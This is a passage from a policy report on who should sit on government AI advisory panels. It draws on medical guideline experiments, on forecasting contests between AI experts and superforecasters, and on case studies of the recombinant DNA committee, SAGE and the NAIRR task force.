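Adding specialists therefore made a group less likely to agree with the research, but the reason is unclear. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics on formal consensus development*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) analysed the individual ratings, along with those of four more groups that took part only by post. On chronic fatigue, before any discussion, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than the mental health professionals did. They rated behavioural therapy about 0.6 points lower, and antidepressants and psychodynamic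 therapy about 0.3 points higher. The specialists were again favouring their own treatments, since the team had recruited some of them through the professional association for cognitive and behavioural therapists.

These opening views do not explain why the GPs came closer to the research. Doctors were prescribing antidepressants for chronic fatigue without evidence that they worked, and the GPs liked them more. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the mix of professions had no significant effect on the groups' median ratings, and concluded that GPs rated much the same in mixed groups as in GP-only groups. Small shifts in ratings may have moved some scenarios across a cutoff. Recordings of four of the meetings showed that clinicians' experience and their beliefs about research affected how they used the evidence.

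Discussion changed ratings only a little. Members whose first rating was one point above their group's median came down by about 0.3 points on average, and those below it went up by as much. On psychodynamic therapy the two professions moved further apart, because the mental health professionals became about 0.2 points less favourable while the GPs' ratings did not change.

In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement within clinical guideline development groups*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) used the same 16 groups, with 135 GPs and 42 mental health professionals, to test whether mixed groups disagreed more. They measured disagreement on each scenario as the average distance of members' ratings from the group's median. The mix of professions, the review and the assumption about budgets each had no significant effect on disagreement.

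Averaging makes a varied group more accurate only if its members' guesses are spread out, and in this experiment adding a second profession did not measurably increase the spread. Carpenter and colleagues' estimates suggest that this is because two people from the same profession would typically have rated the same scenario about two points apart, more than the average gap between the professions on any treatment. A member's profession was a weak guide here to whether they would bring a different view. With only eight groups of each type, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

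The finding about the literature review is the more practical one, because a government can give any group of experts a good summary of the evidence. In this experiment, groups that had one were more likely to agree with the research.

### More conservative does not mean more correct

*Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) cites five studies from Hutchings and Raine's review that compared panels from one discipline with panels from several. In all five, the multidisciplinary panels made more conservative recommendations. Eccles and colleagues pointed out that there is no gold standard to check the recommendations against, although people usually take the finding as a reason to prefer mixed panels.

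The number of approvals alone doesn't show which of two panels judged better. Suppose a panel of surgeons approves an operation for 70 of 100 indications, and a mixed panel approves it for 45 of those 70. If the operation helps in 60 of the 70, including all 45, the surgeons have wrongly approved 10 indications and the mixed panel has wrongly rejected 15. If it helps in only 50, again including all 45, the surgeons have made 20 mistakes and the mixed panel 5. The mistakes may also differ in seriousness, since a needless operation may do more or less harm than a missed one.

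Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006) made the same point in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review for the World Health Organization. Differently composed groups make different recommendations, but that does not show which composition gives the best ones. The reviewers thought the case for multidisciplinary groups rested largely on logic, and the logic is reasonable. Members of different professions are together more likely to find all the relevant evidence and notice practical problems. People are also more willing to follow guidelines that their own profession helped write, though that does not make the guidelines more accurate.

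Fretheim and colleagues reported some direct evidence against relying on specialists alone. One study found that clinical experts' recommendations for heart attacks, in textbooks and leading journals, often conflicted with the combined results of randomised trials. Another found that, among people who write reviews of medical research, those with more expertise in the subject had stronger opinions before they started, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods. On balance, the older research also suggested that varied groups can make better decisions than uniform ones, although conflict between members sometimes cancels the benefit.

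In England, the body that issues national treatment guidelines has acted on such worries by limiting the role of subject experts. When Fretheim and colleagues described its rules, these experts sat with the guideline group and joined fully in the discussion, but could not vote and took no part in the final wording. World Health Organization evaluators had called the body a leading agency internationally, but nobody seems to have tested whether this rule improved its guidelines.

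### How much carries over to AI

The GPs in Raine's experiment were generalists only by comparison with the specialists beside them. The participants had on average 17 years of relevant experience and treated these conditions daily. The GPs' closest counterparts in AI are AI generalists, and the experiment included no one comparable to an economist or a lawyer on an AI panel. It gives no reason to think that a group of policy generalists would be better at judging a model's ability to break into a bank's network than people who test such models for a living.

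The specialists were also ordinary clinicians. The team picked clinicians at random from national lists and invited them by post, and about 6% of the GPs and 16% of the mental health professionals joined the groups that met. Most governments choose their AI experts for their distinguished records. A panel of leading researchers might follow the evidence more closely than these specialists did, or might have stronger opinions that are harder to change.

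The largest difference between medicine and AI is in the evidence. A group of GPs could do well by reading a review of the trials, because the trials existed and a treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy does not change much from year to year. A review of published research on frontier AI mostly describes models that companies have already replaced. The people who have tested the newest model hold most of the knowledge about it, so a panel without them would have little to read. Medical knowledge also ages, and the US National Institutes of Health treated its consensus panels' statements as historical documents after five years, according to the 2016 account of RAND's method.

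Carpenter and colleagues expected their results to hold for other conditions with unclear causes, in which psychological and social factors matter, but perhaps not for conditions with a clearer cause. A similar distinction may apply to AI policy. How a school or hospital will adapt to AI depends on many interacting causes, and experience with frontier models may be of little help there. Whether a model can write a working cyberattack is closer to a technical question, and specialists probably have a larger advantage on it.

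The tendency to favour one's own methods seems more likely to carry over to AI panels, because it is not specific to medicine. It could make a panel more cautious or less. Someone who designs tests for dangerous capabilities may think that more models need those tests, while someone who builds safeguards at an AI company may think the safeguards are good enough, even apart from any financial interest in the company. "Conservative" is therefore ambiguous when applied to an AI panel, because a panel that issues fewer warnings is more conservative about interfering with companies but less conservative about risk.

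Fretheim and colleagues looked for studies of how group composition affects advice on public health or the organisation of health systems, and found none. Such advice involves many interests and has few clean trials to draw on, which makes it the closest medical equivalent to most of what governments ask of AI groups.

### Do generalists and specialists want different AI rules?

In *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors* (January 2026), Trein, Lemke and Varone asked more than 190 respondents in France, Germany and Switzerland whether they wanted one set of rules for AI across the whole economy or separate rules for each sector. The respondents were organisations and individuals, some involved in governing AI in banking, health and social welfare and others from the new field of AI policy. The study measured preferences and did not convene any panels.

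Trein and colleagues used "generalist" for organizations active in several policy areas, such as trade unions and public interest groups, and "specialist" for those working mostly in one, such as occupational associations and public administrations. A doctors' association is a specialist in this sense even if none of its members has ever examined an AI model, so the study doesn't show what specialists in frontier AI would prefer.

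Using Bayesian regression, which estimates both the size of a link and its uncertainty, they found that generalists were more likely than specialists to favour encompassing rules over sectoral ones. They called this evidence "indicative". The difference was most pronounced when respondents considered whether their own field should come under a broader AI framework. Respondents in fields with many specialists, such as health, were markedly less willing to accept this. An earlier conference version, Trein, Lemke and Varone's *General or Sectoral Regulation*, also covered the United States and reported that respondents who thought AI an important issue were less supportive of integrated rules.

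These preferences, like the surgeons' ratings, lean towards the arrangement people work in. But there are no trials to show whether a single AI law or a set of sectoral rules is better, and part of the disagreement is about who should have authority. Mittelsteadt wanted more non-technical experts because AI affects so many fields. A panel with non-technical generalists who work across those fields might well give a government the opposite advice from one with non-technical specialists who each defend a single field.

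*Policy Integration for Realists* (Trein and Varone, 2026) reported on a survey of more than 190 organisations in the same three countries. Many considered an encompassing approach to AI important, but most thought that a fully integrated framework would be unenforceable and that sectoral policies were more realistic. A government that asks its experts only which rules would be best may therefore get a plan that most of them don't expect to work.

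## Who has judged the pace of AI better, AI experts or skilled generalist forecasters?

Anyone can check a forecast once its date arrives, which isn't true of a judgment that one AI law is better than several sectoral ones. Advisory groups make forecasts all the time, often without noticing. A group that leaves AI out of a ten-year plan for hospital staffing is in effect predicting that models will improve slowly, while one that wants companies to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon is predicting that models will soon be good enough for the test to matter. Since laws take years to pass, a group that misjudges the pace by five years may recommend a rule that arrives too late to be useful.

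The generalists in forecasting contests are mostly superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions across many subjects, usually without special training in them. They aren't policy generalists, and most would not know how to draft a regulation. But comparing them with AI experts is a clean test of whether good general judgement can make up for not knowing the field.

A political science study found that experts predicted political outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cited it as a reason to doubt AI experts' foresight too. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days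 ahead.

### Scoring a forecast

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1.

Suppose an adviser believes there is a 70% chance that some AI model will pass a particular hacking test by the end of the year. If she says 70%, she will score 0.09 if a model passes and 0.49 if none does. By her own beliefs, she should expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to get the minister's attention, she should expect 0.30, and if she plays safe with 50% she will get 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and says p should expect a score of

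(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, and statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Committees that write "likely" or "could" give nobody anything to score.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, ran an early AI forecasting contest in 2018 and 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that its users had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by 2020. That is much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

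### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the most direct comparison of specialists and generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons, climate change and long-run risks to humanity. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the year 2100. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 short-run questions were known.

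Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like being at the third percentile of a class.

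The questions may explain part of this tie, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which take little expertise to forecast. Individual participants were less accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. On these questions, combining forecasts mattered much more than who made them. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups.

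The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI systems actually reached on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

| Result reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
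| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group thought any of the four outcomes was likely, but the experts put about two and a half times as much probability on what happened. On the olympiad, the superforecasters would get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored much better than either.

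If the four results were independent, we could multiply their probabilities. The superforecasters would then have given the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. However, the results are not independent, because better language models raise all four scores at once. If an olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, only the olympiad forecasts would matter (2.3% from the superforecasters and 8.6% from the experts), and the factor would be less than 4. The true factor is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65, so the experts have a real advantage, but it comes from roughly one surprise.

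### What the experts knew that the superforecasters didn't

Some of the gap between experts and superforecasters came from knowledge of recent news. In July 2022, as the tournament was starting, Google's Minerva model raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance in the first round that the record would pass 55% by 2024. It stood at 69.6% by June 2023. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, and Steinhardt thought they might have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

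An advisory group can fix a gap like that with a good briefing, but it cannot so easily learn about the newest models, because the best-informed people may be obliged not to share what they know. In a comment under Steinhardt's article, a participant in the tournament wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known the result of GPT-4, OpenAI's next big model, many months before the public.

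Among the forecasters he could compare, Steinhardt ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally a group of superforecasters he had hired through another platform, Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts, and he had to use later Metaculus forecasts in place of results that were not yet in. The ranking still shows that generalist forecasters vary widely, since an open crowd came top and a paid group of proven forecasters came bottom.

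He also noticed that experts he had talked to informally a year earlier had badly underestimated progress, while those who had to write down probabilities, for a small reward, did well. If writing down probabilities made the difference, a government will get better forecasts from the same experts by asking for numbers than by asking for general impressions.

The experts' lead may come from a tendency to expect great things of their own field, like the surgeons who rated their own operation highly. In the same tournament, domain experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against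 forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In AI since 2022, the same optimism would have made experts' forecasts more accurate even if they had no better insight, and the tournament can't show which of the two explains their lead.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and generalist forecasters hardly changed their views on long-run threats to humanity during four months of discussion, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists remained more pessimistic, above all about AI. Scores on the short-run questions do not settle the dispute, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views of any long-run risk.

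### Forecasts made since 2025

Later forecasts used harder tests, and most were again too low. The best came from an unusual group, the people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025 on how far AI would progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analysed the 421 responses. It found that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

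Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They were slightly too high on a test of fixing real software bugs, forecasting 88% when the result was 80.9%. They were much too low on Cybench, which is drawn from professional hacking competitions, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%. Those in the group who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than the rest.

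Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had publicly argued that progress would be fast, underestimated progress on FrontierMath despite having more information. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. The score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

That miss is one of many in Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which assesses 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers would have done pretty well if they had expected what leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario with an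 especially rapid takeoff, underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Its figure for September 2026 was $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's most striking example is a forecast from December 2024, when more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress.

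The superforecasters have since caught up with the experts, and on some questions moved past them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute's panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The survey asked for the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Nearly all the progress that the three groups expected by the end of the year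 had come within weeks.

The superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, and the experts expect it in 2030. Between the summer of 2025 and this survey, the superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Superforecasters are skilled at updating on evidence, and they seem to have done so here. A government that had chosen between the two groups based on the 2022 tournament would have been relying on a difference that had largely disappeared by 2026.

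### From test scores to advice

All these results come from one period in which AI kept beating expectations, which favours forecasters who expect fast progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions that found weak signs that forecasters had expected progress too soon. If progress slows, the ranking could reverse. Averaging a group's forecasts also doesn't help when all its members err in the same direction.

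The "experts" in these contests also had varied backgrounds. Only 32 of the 80 in the 2022 tournament were AI experts, and the organisers had screened applicants on publications and work history, which need not include testing large models. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about advanced AI, so the experts may have expected faster progress than the typical AI researcher did. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier report from the institute's panel, lists 63 computer scientists among 277 experts, along with 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank staff. Zenner would probably have called many of the computer scientists AI generalists, as well as many of the researchers who guessed 2054, since someone can publish at a top conference without ever having tested a frontier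 model. No contest has scored frontier specialists separately, so the strongest version of Zenner's argument remains untested.

Company leaders are the nearest thing to a frontier group, and they have reasons to be bold, since a dramatic forecast helps to raise money and hire staff. They also see models before anyone else does, which may be why Todd found their forecasts so close. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a small website called AI Forecast Ledger, gives a harsher count of prominent predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed. Three of those came from the heads of AI companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. The two verdicts are compatible, because a pass-or-fail grade treats a prediction that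 comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. For a government drafting a law, a forecast that is a year too early does much less damage than one that is 28 years too late, though a panel that took every leader's date at face value would raise false alarms fairly often.

The fourth miss is the most useful for choosing members. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and their numbers look set to grow. In a June 2026 interview quoted in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet Townhall, Hinton explained that cheaper scans had led hospitals to do more of them. He also admitted, "I didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do." He had based his picture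 of the job on one former student, who disliked talking to people and only read scans. Hinton's view of the technology held up fairly well, and there are now about a hundred federally approved systems for reading scans. But he misjudged how hospitals work, which a hospital manager could have explained to him.

Experts can also underestimate the pace of AI. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. The experts knew biology well but had not kept up with AI models, and most expected AI to cross one critical threshold only after 2030. It had already done so in early 2025.

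The AI Digest crowd had the same trouble with questions that weren't about test scores. Its members expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Their revenue ranges were also too narrow. The ranges that respondents were 80% sure of contained the true revenue figure only 58% of the time, compared with 87% for the software-bug test. Epoch AI thought one cause was the lack of good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Forecasters did get some social questions right. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

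*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. A government expert group could run a tournament among its members at almost no cost, and within a year or two the chair would know whose estimates to give more weight on each subject.

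Ministers mostly need answers to what forecasters call conditional questions, such as how many cyberattacks there would be if companies had to test models before release, compared with how many there would be if they didn't. None of the contests scored such questions, which are hard to score because only one of the two futures ever happens. For ordinary questions, a government may no longer need to appoint a skilled forecaster. AI systems have drawn level with superforecasters on a broad set of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On conditional questions, the researchers interviewed for the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Human advisers therefore have the most to contribute on conditional questions, where nobody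 yet has a track record.

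## What have specialist-led panels missed?

Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he understood the software better than he understood hospitals. Critics have made much the same complaint about whole panels of specialists. Three such panels left unusually full records. One wrote American safety rules for gene splicing in the 1970s, another advised the British government during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the third designed a national computing service for AI researchers in the United States.

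Critics tend to blame the choice of members when a panel like these misses something, and sometimes they are right. In other cases, officials may have given the panel a badly framed question, which better members would not have fixed just by answering it more skilfully. Or ministers may have needed several kinds of advice and arranged for only one, which the panel provided. A rough test is to imagine replacing a few members and changing nothing else. If the mistake would probably have happened anyway, the membership did not cause it.

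The three cases can't show that specialists miss more than generalists do. The cases are well documented partly because people complained about them, and nobody ran a panel of generalists for comparison.

### Safety rules for gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that an altered laboratory bacterium might cause an epidemic. In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, responded by setting up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. All its original members were scientists. They had to decide which experiments laboratories should avoid and how strictly to contain the others.

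The committee agreed its rules in December 1975, at a meeting in California. Donald Fredrickson, who had become the NIH's director a few months before the meeting, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee's chairman telephoned to tell him the rules were ready. The chairman came back to the meeting deflated and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them."

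Fredrickson held the hearing in February 1976 with a second committee, which he had revived to advise on policy while the first dealt with the science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *NIH Director's Advisory Committee meets to discuss recombinant DNA guidelines*. The NIH issued the guidelines that June. They were timely, because the scientists' voluntary agreements were breaking down and opponents in several towns wanted to regulate or ban the research locally. Other federal agencies readily adopted the guidelines for the work they funded.

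Within six months, though, the guidelines needed revising. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists had most lacked "the counsel of experts on infections", who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. He also thought the rules needed more work on viral DNA and on species that already exchange DNA in nature. So the committee's mix of members was wrong mainly because it lacked specialists from a neighbouring field.

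The other gap was administrative. The guidelines had no procedure for amending them, and they barely changed for the next two and a half years while the science advanced. Fredrickson blamed the NIH for this, though he noted that copying a regulator's formal procedures could have made the rules even harder to update. The scientists had also added to the delays. They didn't want committees at their own universities second-guessing their experiments, so they had asked for central decisions, and then had to wait for the NIH to approve every change to a project. Someone who had run a licensing system might have warned them that central approval would be slow.

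Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and opponents brought two lawsuits. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, then ordered changes to the committee. On 29 December 1978 it gained 14 new members, six of them non-biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). About a third of its 25 members were now non-scientists. The Secretary replaced the NIH's director as the person who appointed members, and the committee took on policy as well as technical questions. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 conference at which scientists agreed their first precautions, was among several people who protested because they feared that lay members would not understand the science, according to the National Library of Medicine.

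The new guidelines, which took effect four days after those appointments, were much looser. They exempted many experiments that scientists now judged harmless, reduced the precautions for others and set out a procedure for regular revision. The new members joined too late to shape these changes. The original committee had begun the revision in January 1977 and had altered its draft after extra meetings with experts on viruses and plant diseases. Outsiders had by then influenced mostly procedure, through public hearings, 170 letters and a long legal review.

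In January 1980, with the broader committee in place, the NIH reduced the containment requirements for some experiments with the common laboratory strain, which researchers used in about 80% of studies. Further revisions followed every few months. Berg's fear looks exaggerated in hindsight, since lay members did not stop the rules from loosening. But they may not have sped up the change either. Evidence that the research was safe was accumulating, there was now a procedure for acting on it, and other industrialised countries with different committees relaxed their rules at about the same time.

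The reform probably helped most in winning acceptance. Fredrickson found the extra procedure a burden, but he thought it meant that even the most fervent opponents could not complain that nobody had consulted the public. Pressure for a new law had also eased, though he attributed that mainly to scientists' appeals to Congress. His praise for the consultation carries some weight because he was defending his own agency and regarded much of the opposition as a dangerous overreaction.

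By 1982 gene splicing had proved generally safe in the laboratory, and doctors were beginning to think about transferring genes into patients. Whether a patient should be the first to receive an altered gene is partly an ethical question, and the original committee of scientists would have had no special authority on it. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that in 1983 a working group from several disciplines recommended that the committee help oversee the first gene transfers into patients. The committee reviewed its first proposal in 1989, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. From 1995 the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration decided jointly which proposals needed the committee's review, and in 2016 the NIH narrowed the committee's role further.

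### The scientists who advised on Covid-19

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, chaired Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) during the pandemic. SAGE has no permanent members, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Its job was to tell ministers what the science showed, not to weigh the economic costs of restrictions or decide policy.

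*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) is the most thorough assessment of how SAGE worked. Baroness Hallett chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, and her report draws on statements from ministers, officials and the scientists who advised them. She concluded that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under intense pressure and did not need fundamental change. She also found several weaknesses, only some of which concerned its membership.

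Vallance and Whitty quickly chose the first participants for their directly relevant skills and, in some cases, their experience of earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the inquiry that people from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had dominated the group that modelled the epidemic. He thought a broader set would have given more robust advice. The course of an epidemic depends heavily on how people behave, but one of the modelling group's chairs said the links between the modellers and the behavioural scientists were at first "non-existent".

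Whitty argued that inviting every representative group would have made the meetings impossibly large and left the scientists less time to challenge each other. Hallett accepted that danger but thought a wider range of backgrounds might have helped challenge orthodox thinking. She recommended a register of willing experts, which the government would refresh through open calls for applications. That would make it easier to find a modeller from a third university without adding a seat.

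SAGE's minutes also hid some of the group's disagreement from ministers, because they set out a single central view and left out minority opinions. Disagreement can make a committee's advice more accurate without ministers learning how much its members disagreed. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling group, thought the minutes gave ministers too few options and steered them towards a particular policy. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that a prime minister given a range of opinions would ask which scientist to listen to and end up relying on one person. Hallett broadly sided with Van-Tam, but wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and to offer several options.

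#### Questions that nobody framed

Other problems began with the people asking for advice. Vallance said the government often asked questions that were too detailed for the evidence available, while the behavioural scientists sometimes received vague requests. Scientists had to spend time clarifying the questions before they could answer them. Many also did not know what the government was trying to achieve. In Wales, a member of the equivalent group asked at his first meeting what the strategy was. He learned that it was essentially to reduce harm, and he was never convinced that it became clearer.

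The most serious example may be from March 2020. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that his group had been slow to model a lockdown in detail, and had spent less time on it than it should have, because he was unsure that ministers would find such radical measures politically acceptable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The inquiry blamed the governments for that delay, and earlier modelling might not have changed their decision. But the modellers had in effect made a political judgement, which was outside their expertise, and narrowed the options before ministers saw them.

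Someone with experience of government might have corrected that guess. From December 2020, the head of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce attended the meetings of SAGE and its modelling group, which helped the scientists better understand which policies were conceivable. This is modest evidence for bringing policy generalists into a technical group. It doesn't show that they need to be full members, since officials normally came as observers, who could ask questions but took no part in the debate. A minister could also have simply told the modellers that no policy had been ruled out.

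#### Advice that ministers did not arrange

Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences. Whitty thought the phrase misleading because economic and social considerations also influenced decisions, as he believed they should. The Government Office for Science, which ran SAGE's secretariat, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that scientific advice was only one of the things that inform decisions and that ministers should not feel bound by it.

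However, the government had no group of outside economists comparable to SAGE. Officials discussed creating one in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury could do the work itself. The Treasury had no model of how a lockdown, or the lack of one, would affect jobs and output. In September 2020 a briefing for the Chancellor described a proposed short lockdown as "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wrote in a note that October, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

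Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, reasonably argued that no toolkit existed when the pandemic began, and that the economic damage would depend on how people changed their behaviour, which nobody could predict. But the Treasury did not consult the behavioural scientists advising SAGE, and it later conceded that it should have made more use of outside experts. Hallett called the Treasury's confidence in its own abilities misplaced.

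SAGE's remit excluded economics, so adding two economists would have changed little, although critics sometimes blame its membership for the lack of economic advice. Ministers needed either a second group or a wider remit for SAGE. Even a second group doesn't guarantee that ministers get economic analysis. Wales set up a socio-economic group in July 2020, and Hallett still found little evidence of substantive economic modelling reaching decision-makers in any of the four nations. Someone has to build the models and collect the data before a panel can use them.

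Ministers also rejected some of the advice they received. In July 2020 they lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was high-risk, and that autumn they imposed weak ones despite warnings. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) argued that an important reason for Britain's poor results was that the government failed to take adequate account of scientific evidence at critical times. Ministers would probably have responded the same way to a different set of scientists.

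### A computing service for AI researchers

Mittelsteadt's main example of technologist rule was the National AI Research Resource Task Force, and anyone can check the complaint against the panel's own work. Congress created the task force in a law that took effect in January 2021. The U.S. Code requires 12 members chosen "from among technical experts in artificial intelligence or related subjects", four each from government, universities and private organisations. The task force's staff also needed expertise in AI or a related field. The members were to investigate whether a shared national computing service for AI research was feasible and advisable, and to draw up a plan for one.

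The NAIRR Task Force's members included the head of a Texas supercomputing centre, a vice-president of Google's cloud business and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford. They held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023), proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, most of it on computers, data and software that researchers, students and some small businesses could use through one website. It also covered governance, security, privacy, evaluation and the order in which to build everything. The plan was thorough as a set of instructions for an agency that had already decided to build the service.

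Mittelsteadt complained that the engineers had focused on what they do best, designing a product. By his count, only two paragraphs of the 104-page document dealt with the underlying question of whether the cost of computing really keeps people outside the big companies from working on AI. He thought market research showed that in most cases it was not a substantial barrier, so the task force had solved a problem that might not exist.

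His count is roughly fair for the economic argument alone. The task force spent about three pages of its introduction on the state of American AI research, but much of that concerned the growth in computer science degrees, the lack of diversity among students and competition with China. In one long paragraph, it argued that access to computing had become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories, and that this was harming innovation. Its main evidence was that private investment in AI had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021 while the number of new companies had fallen. But that number can fall for other reasons, such as investors preferring to put more money into firms they already know. An economist would have wanted to rule those out before calling the effect on growth "evident", as the task force did.

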